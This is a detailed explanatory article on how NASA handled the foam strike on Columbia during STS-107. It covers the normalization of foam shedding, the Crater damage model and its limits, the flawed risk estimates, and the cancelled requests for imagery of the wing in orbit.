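# How NASA Handled the Foam Strike on Columbia During the STS-107 Mission

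## The shuttle's foam and how its loss came to be treated as maintenance

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off from Kennedy Space Center on January 16, 2003, with seven astronauts aboard, on a 16-day science mission called STS-107. At 81.7 seconds into the climb, a piece of insulating foam about two feet long came off the shuttle's fuel tank. It hit the left wing 0.2 seconds later at a relative speed of roughly 400 to 600 miles an hour. NASA's photo analysts first noticed the strike the next morning in launch footage. Engineers spent the following week trying to work out what it had done, and senior managers concluded that repairs to any damage could wait until the shuttle was home. On February 1, during re-entry, hot gas came through a hole in the wing's leading edge and melted the aluminum behind it. Columbia broke up over Texas, and all seven astronauts died.

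The fullest account of these decisions is the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). The 13-member Board, led by retired admiral Harold Gehman, reviewed some 30,000 documents and gave NASA's history and culture as much weight as the foam itself. Its members wanted to know why NASA had kept flying for two decades with a fault that violated the shuttle's design rules.

### The tank, the foam and the heat shield

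At launch, a shuttle consisted of the orbiter (the winged vehicle that carried the crew), two solid-fuel boosters, and the external tank, a 154-foot cylinder that fed the orbiter's main engines. The tank held liquid oxygen at minus 297 degrees Fahrenheit and liquid hydrogen at minus 423. Without foam insulation, the propellants would have boiled and thick ice would have formed on the outside of the tank. That ice could have broken loose at launch and hit the orbiter, so the foam was partly meant to prevent debris.

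Machines sprayed an inch or two of foam over most of the tank. Around awkward fittings, workers sprayed it by hand in layers and then shaved it to shape. They made the two bipod ramps this way. The ramps were wedges roughly two feet long that covered the points where the bipod, a two-legged strut, joined the tank to the front of the orbiter. Inspectors could look at a finished ramp but had no approved way to test its inside. Technicians who later cut open three ramps for the Board found flaws under the surface, probably from the hand spraying.

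The orbiter's heat shield consisted mainly of brittle tiles on the underside and hard panels of reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC) along the front of each wing, where re-entry temperatures approached 3,000 degrees. Parts of the shield were so delicate that a light press of the thumbnail left a mark. Each wing had 22 RCC panels, which manufacturers made by baking resin-soaked fabric until it turned to carbon. The foam hit Columbia at or very near the eighth panel on the left wing.

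### Who answered to whom

Ron Dittemore was the Space Shuttle Program Manager. About two weeks before each launch, senior managers held a Flight Readiness Review, where they signed a certificate that the shuttle was fit to fly and that they accepted the remaining risk. Once the shuttle was in orbit, problems too big for the flight director went to the Mission Management Team. Linda Ham chaired that team on STS-107 and reported directly to Dittemore.

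Ham's team got its engineering advice from the Mission Evaluation Room, a support office at Johnson Space Center in Houston. After the strike, NASA and contractor engineers formed a Debris Assessment Team under Rodney Rocha and Pam Madera. The engineers presented their results to the Mission Evaluation Room, whose manager then summarized them for Ham's team, so Ham's team received the analysis secondhand.

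Between flights, the Program Requirements Control Board, which Dittemore also chaired, decided whether a problem seen on one mission was an In-Flight Anomaly. If it was, an assigned NASA organization had to fix it or show that it was harmless before the next launch.

### The rule against debris, and the labels that replaced it

The shuttle's original specification prohibited any debris from the tank's "critical zone" on the pad or during ascent, except material that heating normally wears away. It also prohibited debris that would endanger the crew or vehicle, or that would "adversely impact turnaround operations", meaning the work of preparing the orbiter for its next flight. Foam that only created extra repairs therefore violated the specification.

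The designers had ruled out debris, so they had little reason to armor the orbiter against it. They required the heat shield to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a penny dropped from a height of one foot. They stated explicitly that the wing's leading edge did not need to survive debris or ice.

The tank shed debris on the first flight, in 1981, despite the rule against it, and workers had to replace more than 300 of Columbia's tiles. Engineers said afterward that they would have had trouble clearing the shuttle to fly if they had known what the tank would shed. Foam loss continued on later flights, and the Board found photographic evidence of it on 65 of the 79 missions with imagery. Orbiters came home with an average of 143 dents in their tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across.

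NASA had a vocabulary for sorting problems like this one, and the Board set out four of its terms:

- In-family: a reportable problem that NASA has previously experienced, analyzed and understood. Performance outside the permitted limits can also count, if it has happened before and the program specifically approves.
- Out-of-family: performance outside the expected range, or something NASA has not previously experienced.
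- Accepted risk: a threat that is known and understood, that nobody can completely eliminate, and whose circumstances are unlikely to recur. NASA considers it tolerable.
- No safety-of-flight issue: a circumstance that is known and understood and poses no threat to the crew or vehicle.

The last two labels contradict each other, since one means there is a threat and the other means there is none. Both also require understanding the problem, and NASA never properly understood why the foam came off.

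The bipod ramps produced some of the largest pieces. Only the left ramp is known to have lost foam, possibly because a propellant line partly shields the right one from the airflow. The Board identified seven cases:

| Flight | Launch | Foam missing at the left ramp | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-7 | June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | In-Flight Anomaly |
| STS-32R | January 1990 | Part of a hole up to 28 inches across | In-Flight Anomaly |
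| STS-50 | June 1992 | About 26 by 10 inches | Two In-Flight Anomalies |
| STS-52 | October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | None: nobody noticed until 2003 |
| STS-62 | March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | None: nobody noticed until 2003 |
| STS-112 | October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | An "action", with no anomaly label |
| STS-107 | January 2003 | 21 to 27 by 12 to 18 inches | In-Flight Anomaly, after the loss |

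NASA formally followed the procedure for STS-7. It declared an In-Flight Anomaly, and at the next Flight Readiness Review managers closed it because workers had repaired the orbiter's heat shield. The closing documents contained nothing about correcting the foam. Engineers later tested the ramp in wind tunnels, and the results favored a shallower slope. The manufacturer changed the angle from 45 degrees to between 22 and 30 degrees, starting with the fourteenth tank. But NASA's formal reason for flying again was still that the damage had been repaired, a reason it could use again after any flight that landed.

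The shuttle returned from STS-50 with a gouge in its tiles nine inches long, the largest area of tile damage in the program up to then. Two offices opened separate anomalies for it. The Integration Office in Houston, which studied how the shuttle's parts affected one another, closed its anomaly two days before the next launch by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", and recorded its reasoning in Integration Hazard Report 37. The External Tank Project, at Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, closed its own on the ground that foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue". NASA had therefore recorded foam loss as both a tolerable danger and no danger, and nobody had to reconcile the two because either was enough to permit a launch.

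After STS-56, in April 1993, NASA again recorded an anomaly for damage to a large area of tile, and this time its rationale for closing the anomaly included a description of the debris as "in-family". That was accurate in the sense that foam had hit the orbiter many times before, but it turned a record of violations into grounds for accepting the next one. The Board compared NASA's "experience base" to an elastic waistband, which stretched to hold larger and larger departures from the design.

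NASA sometimes acted on these labels. In November 1997, STS-87 returned with 308 hits, which NASA classed as out-of-family, and engineers spent nine flights thinning and venting the foam on the panels responsible. They closed the anomaly after reducing the shedding to an "acceptable level," which the Board noted was simply the amount of foam loss NASA was used to.

### STS-112 and the review that cleared the next flights

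On October 7, 2002, 33 seconds after the launch of the shuttle Atlantis on STS-112, a corner of the left bipod ramp came off and hit the ring that attached one of the boosters to the tank. It left a mark four inches wide and three inches deep in the ring's insulation. The Intercenter Photo Working Group, which reviewed launch footage, recommended classifying the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly. NASA had used that label for every earlier bipod loss it knew about.

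The Program Requirements Control Board, chaired by Dittemore and with Ham present, declined. It instead gave the External Tank Project an "action", which does not hold up a launch, to find the root cause and propose a correction. The action was first due on December 5, although the next mission, STS-113, was to launch on November 10. The due date then slipped until after the planned return of STS-107, so NASA was set to fly two missions before learning why the foam had come off. Managers were also trying to protect a tight space station schedule at the time.

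On October 31, at the Flight Readiness Review for STS-113, the External Tank Project's manager, Jerry Smelser, presented two slides on the loss. In the first, which gave the background, he said foam loss had "never been" a safety-of-flight issue. That was true mainly in that NASA had not treated it as one. He also said that more than 100 tanks had flown with "only 3 documented instances" of significant loss from a bipod ramp. The Board lists four that NASA had recorded by then, including STS-112, and NASA had no usable picture of the left ramp from about 40 flights.

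The second slide gave the reasons for flying.

Smelser stated that the finished ramp had not changed since STS-54, and that the design, process and equipment had not changed over the last 60 tanks. Both statements were false. The manufacturer had altered the ramp's profile starting with tank 76, and STS-112 had flown with tank 115. The argument would have been poor even if both statements had been true, because a ramp that had already shed foam would continue to shed it if nothing changed.

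The next argument was that foam had caused no safety-of-flight damage in 112 flights. That record left out other kinds of debris, such as the booster debris that knocked a tile off Atlantis on STS-27R in 1988 and nearly caused a burn-through. More importantly, only a handful of those flights had lost a large piece of foam from the bipod ramp, and so few safe outcomes prove very little. If each such loss had carried a one-in-four chance of destroying the shuttle, four in a row would still have ended safely nearly a third of the time.

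The slide also offered assurance that the workers all had more than 20 years' experience and used validated processes, and that inspection had not changed. It listed tank 115 among their work, but that tank had just lost a foam ramp, so these safeguards had already failed to prevent a loss.

Smelser put the probability of losing ramp foam at "no higher/no lower than previous flights" and concluded that the tank was safe to fly with "no added risk". The Board pointed out that he could as accurately have said the probability was just as high as before. No engineering analysis supported his conclusion, because the findings of the root-cause study were not yet available. Neither Ham nor Dittemore challenged the rationale at the review, though Ham called it "lousy" later, during Columbia's flight.

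NASA's associate administrator for safety did question Smelser's rationale, and examined both it and the older hazard report. After some discussion, the participants agreed to call foam shedding an "accepted risk" rather than "not a safety-of-flight issue". The new label was more cautious on paper, since it meant conceding that foam could threaten the orbiter. But foam shedding still did not meet NASA's own definition of an accepted risk, because its cause was unknown and it had just recurred.

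The new wording had little effect. Managers signed the certificate for STS-113. Engineers did not change the tanks for that flight or for STS-107, and they did not update Hazard Report 37. When the Flight Readiness Review for STS-107 met on January 9, 2003, its documents did not discuss the STS-112 foam. The rules did not require them to, because the problem was classified only as an action. Even after the accident, Dittemore told reporters that managers had been "comfortable" with their earlier risk assessments. The Board thought that a more serious classification of the STS-112 foam loss might have changed how managers reacted to the strike on Columbia, or might have kept STS-107 on the ground. Nobody can test that, but an In-Flight Anomaly would at least have required someone to address the problem before the next launch.

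### The 99 percent estimate

At the same review, NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99 percent probability that foam would not come off the same area again, although nobody had changed the ramp. It based the estimate on the rate of bipod foam loss over 61 flights.

The sample ran from the last bipod ramp loss NASA knew of to STS-112, and the calculation treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to fail. One loss in 61 flights with two ramps each is 1 in 122, or 0.8 percent, which would explain the figure.

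Almost everything about this sample lowered the estimated rate. Starting the count just after a loss guaranteed a long stretch with no recorded loss and left out STS-7, STS-32R and STS-50. Including the right ramp, which had never been seen to lose foam, halved the rate. The calculation also counted flights with no pictures of the ramp as flights with no loss. The 61 flights included two losses that nobody had noticed, on STS-52 and STS-62, so the true count was at least three. The Board called the calculation a "sleight-of-hand effort", which suggests intent, though careless work could have produced the same errors.

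The Board counted only the 72 flights on which someone could see whether the left ramp was intact. The ramp lost foam on seven of them, or 9.7 percent. If each flight independently carried that risk, the chance of at least one loss in the two flights NASA was about to make was 1 − (65/72)², or roughly 18 percent.

This is partly hindsight, because the seven losses include STS-107 itself and two cases that came to light only after the accident. But the four losses NASA had on record, in the 71 usable flights up to STS-112, still give a chance of about 11 percent over two flights, while the safety office's figure implies about 2 percent. These are the odds of foam coming off, and nobody at the review had tried to estimate the odds of it destroying a shuttle.

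### Normalization of deviance

The Board called this history "normalization of deviance", a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed in a 1996 book about the shuttle Challenger. Challenger was lost in 1986 after rubber O-ring seals failed in one of its boosters. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* defines the term as the process by which departures from norms become ingrained in an organization through production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture.

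In the Board's account, the most important decision is the first one to keep flying after something happens that the design does not allow. Engineers conclude that the shuttle can tolerate the event, and their conclusion becomes a precedent. When the event happens again, it looks like expected behavior, and each safe landing is treated as more evidence that the next launch will be safe. The physicist Richard Feynman had objected to this reasoning after Challenger, arguing that erosion of the O-rings was a sign that something was wrong and could not be evidence of safety.

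This process does not require anyone to be reckless. Feynman compared the process to Russian roulette, but the Board thought the comparison worked only in hindsight, because a person playing roulette knows about the bullet. NASA's managers looked at foam strikes one at a time, with many uneventful flights in between, and each decision seemed reasonable when they made it. The Board was more critical of the program's safety staff, who were supposed to provide a check but stayed silent.

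Vaughan has since written that in both accidents technical experts "defined risk away". This is not independent support for the Board's diagnosis, because Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of its report that compares the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history. The evidence for the diagnosis has to come from the closure documents and the review slides, which fit it well.

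Before Challenger, engineers had documented their growing alarm about the O-rings, but the Board found no similar record for foam. Tile damage had seemed normal from the beginning. NASA budgeted money and time for replacing tiles before the first shuttle flew, and it easily came to treat dents from foam as more of the same work. But that experience was almost entirely with tiles, and NASA had never tested what a piece of bipod foam would do to the leading edge of a wing.

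## How engineers estimated the damage with the Crater model

The engineers on the Debris Assessment Team had no test of a comparable impact, so they had to calculate what the foam had done to Columbia. They estimated the foam's size, speed and path from film, put those estimates into formulas to predict how deep it would cut, and then used the predicted damage to work out how hot the wing would get during re-entry.

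### What the film showed

NASA filmed launches from a dozen sites on the ground, and cameras at five of them were supposed to track the shuttle until it was out of view. Two of the five did not capture the strike. Of the other three, one lost track of Columbia, one was out of focus because of a badly maintained lens, and one saw only the top of the left wing. No fragments appeared to pass over the top of the wing, so the photo analysts concluded that the foam had hit somewhere below the leading edge.

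On Saturday, January 18, analysts at Boeing, a major shuttle contractor, estimated that the debris measured either 20 by 20 by 2 inches or 20 by 16 by 6 inches. They put its speed at about 750 feet per second and the impact angle at less than 20 degrees. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later called these estimates "remarkably accurate". The length and width were close to the later figures in NASA's *Columbia's Last Mission* (2011). But the larger estimate has 2.4 times the volume of the smaller one (1,920 cubic inches against 800), and the Board's best figure, about 1,200, lies between them.

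The engineers also had to assume that the debris was foam, which turned out to be correct. Daniel Mazanek, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, pointed out in an e-mail quoted by Spaceflight Now that a block of solid ice with the same dimensions would weigh about 63 pounds, compared with 2.67 pounds for foam.

The impact point was harder to determine. *Preliminary Debris Transport Assessment of Debris Impacting Orbiter Lower Surface* (Ortiz, Green and colleagues, 2003) described the debris as hitting the tiles under the wing. In the team's later trajectory work, twelve scenarios ended on tile and only one on the RCC of the leading edge. This may be partly why the engineers focused mostly on tile.

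### The equation and its limits

Crater began as a 1966 formula for the damage that micrometeoroids might do to Apollo spacecraft. Engineers adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985, and normally used it on launch day to check whether ice falling from the tank would be dangerous. Before STS-107, nobody had used it to assess a shuttle already in orbit. The equation is:

```
       0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρP^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3)
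p  =  ----------------------------------------------------
                     ST^(1/4) × ρT^(1/6)
```

- p: the depth of the cut
- L and d: the length and diameter of the piece of foam
- ρP: the density of the foam
- V: the part of the foam's speed that is perpendicular to the tile
- V*: the perpendicular speed needed to break the tile's hard coating
- ST: the compressive strength of the tile
- ρT: the density of the tile
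- 0.0195: a constant chosen to fit test results

The Board's list of symbols defines V as the component of velocity "at right angle to foam", apparently a slip for "tile". Only the perpendicular component counts, because foam that skims along a surface does little damage. At 720 feet per second and an angle of 13 degrees, the perpendicular speed is 720 × sin 13°, or about 162 feet per second. At 6 degrees it is about 75 feet per second, so an error of a few degrees can change the answer greatly.

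Size matters too. If the speeds, angle and materials stay the same, depth varies as (L/d)^0.45 × d. For a test cylinder 3/8 of an inch across and 3 inches long, that comes to 0.96. For a cylinder 6 inches across and 20 inches long, it comes to 10.3, so the predicted cut is about 11 times deeper. Anyone can do this arithmetic, but the answer is only trustworthy if large pieces of foam behave like small ones, and nobody had checked. The Board compared the range of the test data with the values for STS-107:

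| Quantity | Tested or validated range | STS-107 analysis | Within range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches | No |
| Block size | Up to 3 × 1 × 1 inches | 20 × 10 × 6 inches | No |
| Diameter (d) | 0.4 to 2.0 inches | 6 inches | No |
| Length ÷ diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 | Yes |
| Foam density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot | Yes |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second | Yes |
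| Tile type | LI-900 | LI-900 and the denser LI-2200 | Partly |

Accounts of the accident give the foam's volume as either 400 or 640 times that of the largest test piece. The first figure uses the Board's estimate of 1,200 cubic inches, and the second uses the engineers' larger estimate of 20 by 16 by 6 inches, or 1,920 cubic inches. NASA had not tested bigger pieces because it did not believe that bigger debris could hit the orbiter. The tests had also hit single tiles, while a real wing has tiles packed side by side.

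A Boeing engineer in Houston ran Crater over the holiday weekend. The engineer had formal training and Boeing's certification, but had used the program only twice before and had reservations about applying it to such a large piece of foam. Until then, more experienced engineers at Boeing's site in Huntington Beach, California, had done or overseen this work. Boeing finished transferring the work to Houston that month.

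The shuttle program had predicted in October 2002 that moving Boeing's work would increase the risk to missions, because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. Staff at Huntington Beach supplied heating data from earlier flights for the Columbia analysis, but nobody asked the Crater experts there to check the results. The Board thought those experts might have warned against using the model so far outside its limits.

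### Damage deeper than the tile

The Boeing slides for the team's main briefing, *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* (Parker, Chao and colleagues, 2003), listed nine combinations of impact point and tile type, and in six of them the predicted cut was deeper than the tile. The worst was 4.7 inches, in a tile 2.6 to 2.8 inches thick. The equation gives that figure if V* is zero, meaning the tile's coating offers no resistance. With a V* of 33 feet per second, which the engineers used elsewhere in the slides, the cut would still be about 4 inches deep.

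At face value, Crater's result meant that the foam had exposed the wing's aluminum skin to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted that possibility, partly because they regarded Crater as conservative. In small tests, it had overpredicted damage, sometimes predicting a cut where the foam had left none.

Crater's overprediction of damage in tests was weak evidence that it would also overpredict the damage from a large piece of foam. According to the slides, the overprediction concerned the tile's coating, which is hard for a small, soft projectile to break. But the coating gives less protection against larger pieces of foam. The threshold speed for breaking it fell from 542 feet per second for a piece of 0.11 cubic inches to 208 for one of 3 cubic inches, and the engineers extrapolated to 33 for the piece that hit Columbia. By their numbers, that piece would have broken through the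 coating easily, and they acknowledged that it could then do significant damage.

The engineers had one flight to compare with, STS-50, which had returned with a half-inch gouge after losing a similar piece of bipod foam. For the estimated conditions of that impact, the equation gave a depth of 0.53 inches. This agreement is limited evidence of the equation's accuracy, because the engineers had to estimate the speed and angle and may have chosen the threshold to fit. Still, it gave no sign that Crater exaggerated the damage from large pieces. Adding two degrees to the angle tripled the predicted depth to 1.6 inches, and the same calculation for STS-107 at 10 degrees gave 3.4 inches.

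Even so, the engineers were probably right that the tile would hold up better than Crater predicted. In tests not run until after the accident, investigators fired foam at a tile-covered landing gear door and, the Board reported, saw insignificant damage at angles below 20 degrees. Foam hitting that door on Columbia would have arrived at only about 5 degrees.

The engineers also argued that Crater does not account for the bottom layer of each tile, which is denser and much stronger than the rest. This omission should make the equation overstate the deepest cuts. But the engineers assumed that the dense layer would survive even in the worst case. They had no test with a large piece of foam to support this, and the later shots at the landing gear door did too little damage to test it.

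The heating analysis started from this assumption. In each tile case, the engineers assumed that 0.2 to 0.4 inches of tile remained. Losing a single tile down to that thickness would heat the structure of the landing gear door to 540 degrees Fahrenheit and an aluminum part at an access panel to 790. The design limit was 350 degrees, yet the slides listed both as "no issue."

The engineers could reach that conclusion because they used looser criteria from a 1996 study of damage by micrometeoroids and orbital debris. These criteria allowed temperatures well above the design limit, and even small holes in noncritical areas, provided the orbiter could land in one piece. "Safe return" in the slides therefore meant that the crew would get home, but the orbiter's wing might need structural repairs. This standard is reasonable for an emergency, but it left less room for error in the earlier steps.

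### The estimate for the leading edge

For the RCC, the engineers used a similar formula based on tests from 1984, in which the projectile was a cylinder of ice 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long. The formula was originally meant to help designers decide how thick the panels needed to be. At 720 feet per second, it gave a damage depth of 0.18 inches at an impact angle of 10 degrees, 0.23 at 15 degrees and 0.28 at 20 degrees. The panels were nominally 0.233 inches thick, so by this formula an impact much steeper than 15 degrees would go through them. The one scenario in which the foam hit the RCC had an angle of 21 degrees.

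The engineers set this prediction aside as well. They had no test data for foam hitting RCC, but because foam is less dense and softer than ice, they judged that an impact at 21 degrees would not penetrate. A soft projectile does crush as it lands and spread out the blow, but their reasoning didn't account for the size of the pieces. The ice cylinder would have weighed a little over an ounce, while the foam weighed about 1.67 pounds, more than 20 times as much.

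The engineers may also have counted the foam's lightness twice. Parker and colleagues gave the foam's density, 2.4 pounds per cubic foot, alongside the RCC predictions. If the formula used that number, it already accounted for the foam being light, and only the foam's softness remained as a reason to expect less damage than it predicted.

Some engineers were uncomfortable with the extrapolation, but the team did not analyze impact damage to the RCC any further. On January 17, before anyone had calculated the damage, Michael Stoner, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, had written in an e-mail that RCC was "extremely resilient to impact type damage" and that the piece of foam did not look big enough to be a serious threat.

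The heating analysis included one RCC case, on the lower edge of panel 9, next to the panel that the foam probably hit. But the engineers assumed that the foam had knocked off only the coating. They calculated that re-entry would then burn away 0.09 inches of the 0.193-inch-thick carbon layer, and again recorded no issue. They did not calculate what would happen if there was a hole.

### The team's verdict and its slides

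The team presented its work to the Mission Evaluation Room at 7 a.m. on January 24. So many engineers came that people lined the hallway. The presenters stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit, and that it was hundreds of times larger than anything in Crater's test data. Many on the team still wanted pictures of the wing, but the engineers concluded that their analysis did not show a safety-of-flight issue. Ham's team heard an oral summary an hour later.

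The conclusion was conditional because the engineers had not finished analyzing the case in which several tiles were missing near the landing gear door. Boeing completed that analysis over the weekend. It assumed a gouge about 7 inches wide and 30 inches long, down to the dense layer, and predicted some damage to the door's structure but no burn-through and no broken seals. Rocha, who had been worried about the overall analysis, discussed it with two Boeing analysts and accepted the result. On January 26 he wrote to NASA managers that there was no safety-of-flight issue. The calculation assumed that Crater's output was correct and that the dense layer would survive, so it could not settle the doubts about either.

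The Board asked how much the slides had contributed to the misunderstanding, and published a critique by Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on the presentation of information. Tufte focused on a slide titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The title sounds like good news about the damage, but "conservatism" refers to the choice of test models. The slide arranges 11 short sentences in six levels of headings and bullet points. The information at the very bottom undermines the rest, because it gives the volume of the ramp as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. Tufte suggested that "Irrelevance of Two Models" would have better described what the data indicated.

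Tufte also objected to the vague wording. "Significant" or "significantly" appears five times on the slide, with meanings that range from a detectable effect in a small test to damage that could kill the crew. A busy manager could easily have read the slide and missed the danger. But one slide was titled "Damage Results From 'Crater' Equations Show Significant Tile Damage", and another warned that a small increase in impact energy could make the damage much worse. When NASA released the charts in February 2003, it cautioned that they left out extensive discussion among the people involved.

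A larger gap in the critique is that it concerns tile. One of Tufte's notes attributes the loss of Columbia to tile damage, though the fatal hole was in the RCC. The slide on RCC was much clearer, but it wrongly stated that an impact at 21 degrees would not be a problem, and better formatting would not have fixed that error. The briefings did focus mainly on tile, and no manager asked about the RCC, but the Board overstated this in finding that the briefings did not address RCC damage at all.

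### Firing foam at the wing

Even after the accident, many people at NASA doubted that foam could have destroyed Columbia. Four days later, Dittemore told reporters they were mistaken if they thought the investigation was focused primarily on foam, as Harwood reported in *Tank foam may not be single 'root cause' of shuttle failure* (2003). NASA engineers continued to rely on Crater, and the Marshall center insisted that the piece of foam could have been no larger than 855 cubic inches. The Board had intended only to oversee the impact tests, but it took a more active part because of these disputes.

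The tests took place at the Southwest Research Institute, which had a nitrogen-powered gun for studying bird strikes on aircraft. Engineers fitted it with a 35-foot rectangular barrel and made projectiles from the same type of foam as the bipod ramp. Each block measured 19 by 11.5 by 5.5 inches and weighed 1.67 pounds. The target was a replica of part of the wing's leading edge, fitted with sensors and filmed by high-speed cameras. RCC panels were scarce, and each could be used for only one shot because hidden damage could distort the result of a second. The engineers therefore practiced on fiberglass panels from Enterprise, an early orbiter, before they tested RCC.

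The first RCC target was a panel 6 that had flown 30 missions on Discovery. The foam left a 5.5-inch crack, which the Board thought would probably not have let in enough hot gas to cause serious damage. The next target was a panel 8 that had flown 26 missions on Atlantis. The foam struck it at 777 feet per second and an angle of 25.1 degrees, making a hole roughly 16 by 17 inches and cracks up to 11 inches long through the rest of the panel.

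The test could not reproduce the strike on Columbia exactly. The engineers aimed where they expected the greatest stress, turned the block so that a full edge would hit the panel, and added three degrees to the angle to account for the foam's spin. This made the angle steeper than the 21 degrees in the team's analysis, so the test does not prove that an impact at 21 degrees would have made a hole. The Board also found that RCC was far tougher than its specification required. But a single shot disproved NASA's long-standing belief that foam did not threaten RCC at all. The ice formula, whose result the team had rejected, had given a damage depth of 0.33 inches at 25 degrees, about 40 percent more than the thickness of the panel.

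## How three requests for pictures in orbit were made and stopped

The engineers could have settled much of their uncertainty by looking at the wing. The foam had probably hit RCC panel 8, but the crew could not see panels 1 to 11, the inner half of the leading edge, from inside the orbiter. Some flights carried a robot arm that could hold a camera over the side. Columbia had no arm on this mission, so an astronaut would have had to go on a spacewalk to see the damage.

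The engineers wanted the Defense Department to photograph the left wing with highly classified equipment far more capable than NASA's own. NASA veterans remembered getting such help in the early 1980s, when they were worried about missing tiles. NASA's 2011 case study describes the formal procedure for requesting it as long established but rarely used. A request was supposed to go through the Mission Evaluation Room to Ham's Mission Management Team, then to the Flight Dynamics Officer in Mission Control, who would contact the military operations center at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado.

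NASA had inspected a damaged shuttle in orbit before. In December 1988, on STS-27R, a large piece of debris hit Atlantis about 85 seconds into the flight. The next day, Mission Control asked the crew to examine the tiles with a camera on the robot arm. The commander, "Hoot" Gibson, had the video sent to engineers on the ground, and later said that Atlantis "looked like it had been blasted by a shotgun". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board contrasted this quick inspection with NASA's response in 2003, and saw the difference as a failure of institutional memory. But even though the engineers had the video, the extent of the damage surprised them after landing, when they counted 707 dings. Pictures of Columbia would not necessarily have led to the right conclusion either.

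### Three requests in five days

The first request came on Friday, January 17, the day the photo analysts found the strike. They had never seen such a large piece of debris hit an orbiter so late in the ascent, and they had no clear view of the impact. Bob Page, who chaired their working group, asked Wayne Hale, the shuttle program's manager for launch integration at Kennedy Space Center, to look into getting pictures of the wing in orbit. Hale held a Top Secret clearance and knew the process from his time as a flight director. He agreed, but by the Board's account he did not call the military until January 22. NASA's case study dates his action to January 20, but the later date fits better with the log entries and e-mails from the day of the cancellation.

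Meanwhile, on Sunday, January 19, Rocha had e-mailed a manager in the Engineering Directorate at Johnson Space Center to ask whether anyone was arranging an inspection by the crew. He never got an answer. The Board counted this as the first of eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage, in addition to the three requests for pictures.

On Tuesday, January 21, Bob White, a manager at United Space Alliance, made the second request. Some of his employees were on the Debris Assessment Team, and they were concerned. White phoned Lambert Austin, who ran the shuttle program's integration office in Houston, to ask what it would take to get pictures. Austin asked the same question of a Defense Department office that supported human spaceflight. He said he was only gathering information, but the office treated his question as a request and began working on it.

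The third request followed that afternoon, after the Debris Assessment Team's first formal meeting. Every member supported asking for pictures, and the team chose Rocha to make the request. At 4:41 p.m. he e-mailed Paul Shack, who managed the Shuttle Engineering Office at Johnson. "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" he wrote. He said that without better pictures, the team's answers might range from acceptable to "horrible", with no way to narrow them down. He also listed ways NASA might respond to damage, such as warming or cooling the orbiter's structure before re-entry and limiting its turns on the way down.

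Rocha sent his e-mail to the Engineering Directorate, which was outside the shuttle program, instead of using the official route. Managers later described the request as an engineering wish rather than an operational need. The engineers had some reason to go through the Directorate. The strike was officially "out-of-family", so under NASA's procedures they should have become a "Tiger Team", with defined responsibilities and a direct link to the program's managers, but nobody gave them that status. They had a deadline for their results but almost no guidance, and they felt more comfortable with their own bosses.

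### The morning of January 22

Hale finally acted on Wednesday morning, after Austin told him that some analysts wanted pictures. He called a Defense Department representative at Kennedy, who was not the designated contact, and asked the military to start planning. Within an hour the representative had contacted U.S. Strategic Command, whose staff began identifying equipment that could photograph Columbia. Hale also asked Phil Engelauf, a senior member of the Mission Operations Directorate, to have the Flight Dynamics Officer make a formal request through the official route, and Engelauf started to arrange it.

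Hale had not asked Ham for permission. Austin phoned to tell her what he and Hale had done, and the Board pieced together what probably happened next. Ham asked Austin who wanted the pictures. He admitted his own part and told her about White's call, which White had made because of his employees on the Debris Assessment Team. Ham then checked with four other people:

- Ralph Roe, head of the shuttle program's Vehicle Engineering Office
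- Loren Shriver, a deputy program manager at United Space Alliance
- David Moyer, the manager on duty in the Mission Evaluation Room
- Engelauf

She asked whether there was a "requirement" for pictures. All four said they had not requested any, did not know of an "official" request and could not identify a requirement. Hale had asked Engelauf that same morning to arrange the pictures. Engelauf presumably answered as he did because no official request had yet gone out.

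At 8:30 a.m., a NASA liaison officer called Strategic Command and canceled the request, within 90 minutes of NASA making it. The officer said NASA had found its own resources and no longer needed help, but NASA had no pictures that showed the damage.

The next day a NASA liaison thanked Strategic Command for its quick response and asked it to confirm future requests through "official channels" before committing resources to them. In the Board's view, managers focused on who was asking for the pictures and did not consider whether the request made sense. They also applied the rules selectively, since they themselves took informal advice from Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert at Johnson who thought pictures were unnecessary.

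At a press briefing in July 2003, Ham said that she had not known about the engineers' requests (Wald and Schwartz, 2003, *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication*). She said she had heard that someone wanted pictures and had spent much of January 22 asking about it, but learned nothing: "It never, never came up."

Some of this is plausible. Rocha's request had gone to Shack, outside Ham's chain of command, and the people Ham questioned all said they knew of no official request. But she knew that someone wanted pictures, because she stopped the effort to get them. If the Board's reconstruction is right, Austin had also pointed her toward the Debris Assessment Team. She never asked the team whether the request was theirs, although it was analyzing the strike.

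The engineers misunderstood the decision too. At 11:45 a.m., Shack e-mailed Rocha that, according to the Mission Evaluation Room, "Orbiter is not requesting any outside imaging help". Rocha had sent Shack the team's request the previous afternoon, so he took this as the reply. In fact, Ham had stopped inquiries that Hale and Austin had started partly in response to Page's request five days earlier. She may never have considered Rocha's e-mail. Nobody explained this to the team, whose members spent part of their next meeting guessing why managers had turned them down.

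### The "mandatory need" test

A manager at United Space Alliance had told Madera, Rocha's co-chair, that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". Madera put the question of whether there was one on that afternoon's agenda. When the Board later asked team members what the phrase meant, most of them shrugged. They thought the need was obvious but could not point to anything that made pictures mandatory, and they concluded that they had not met the requirement.

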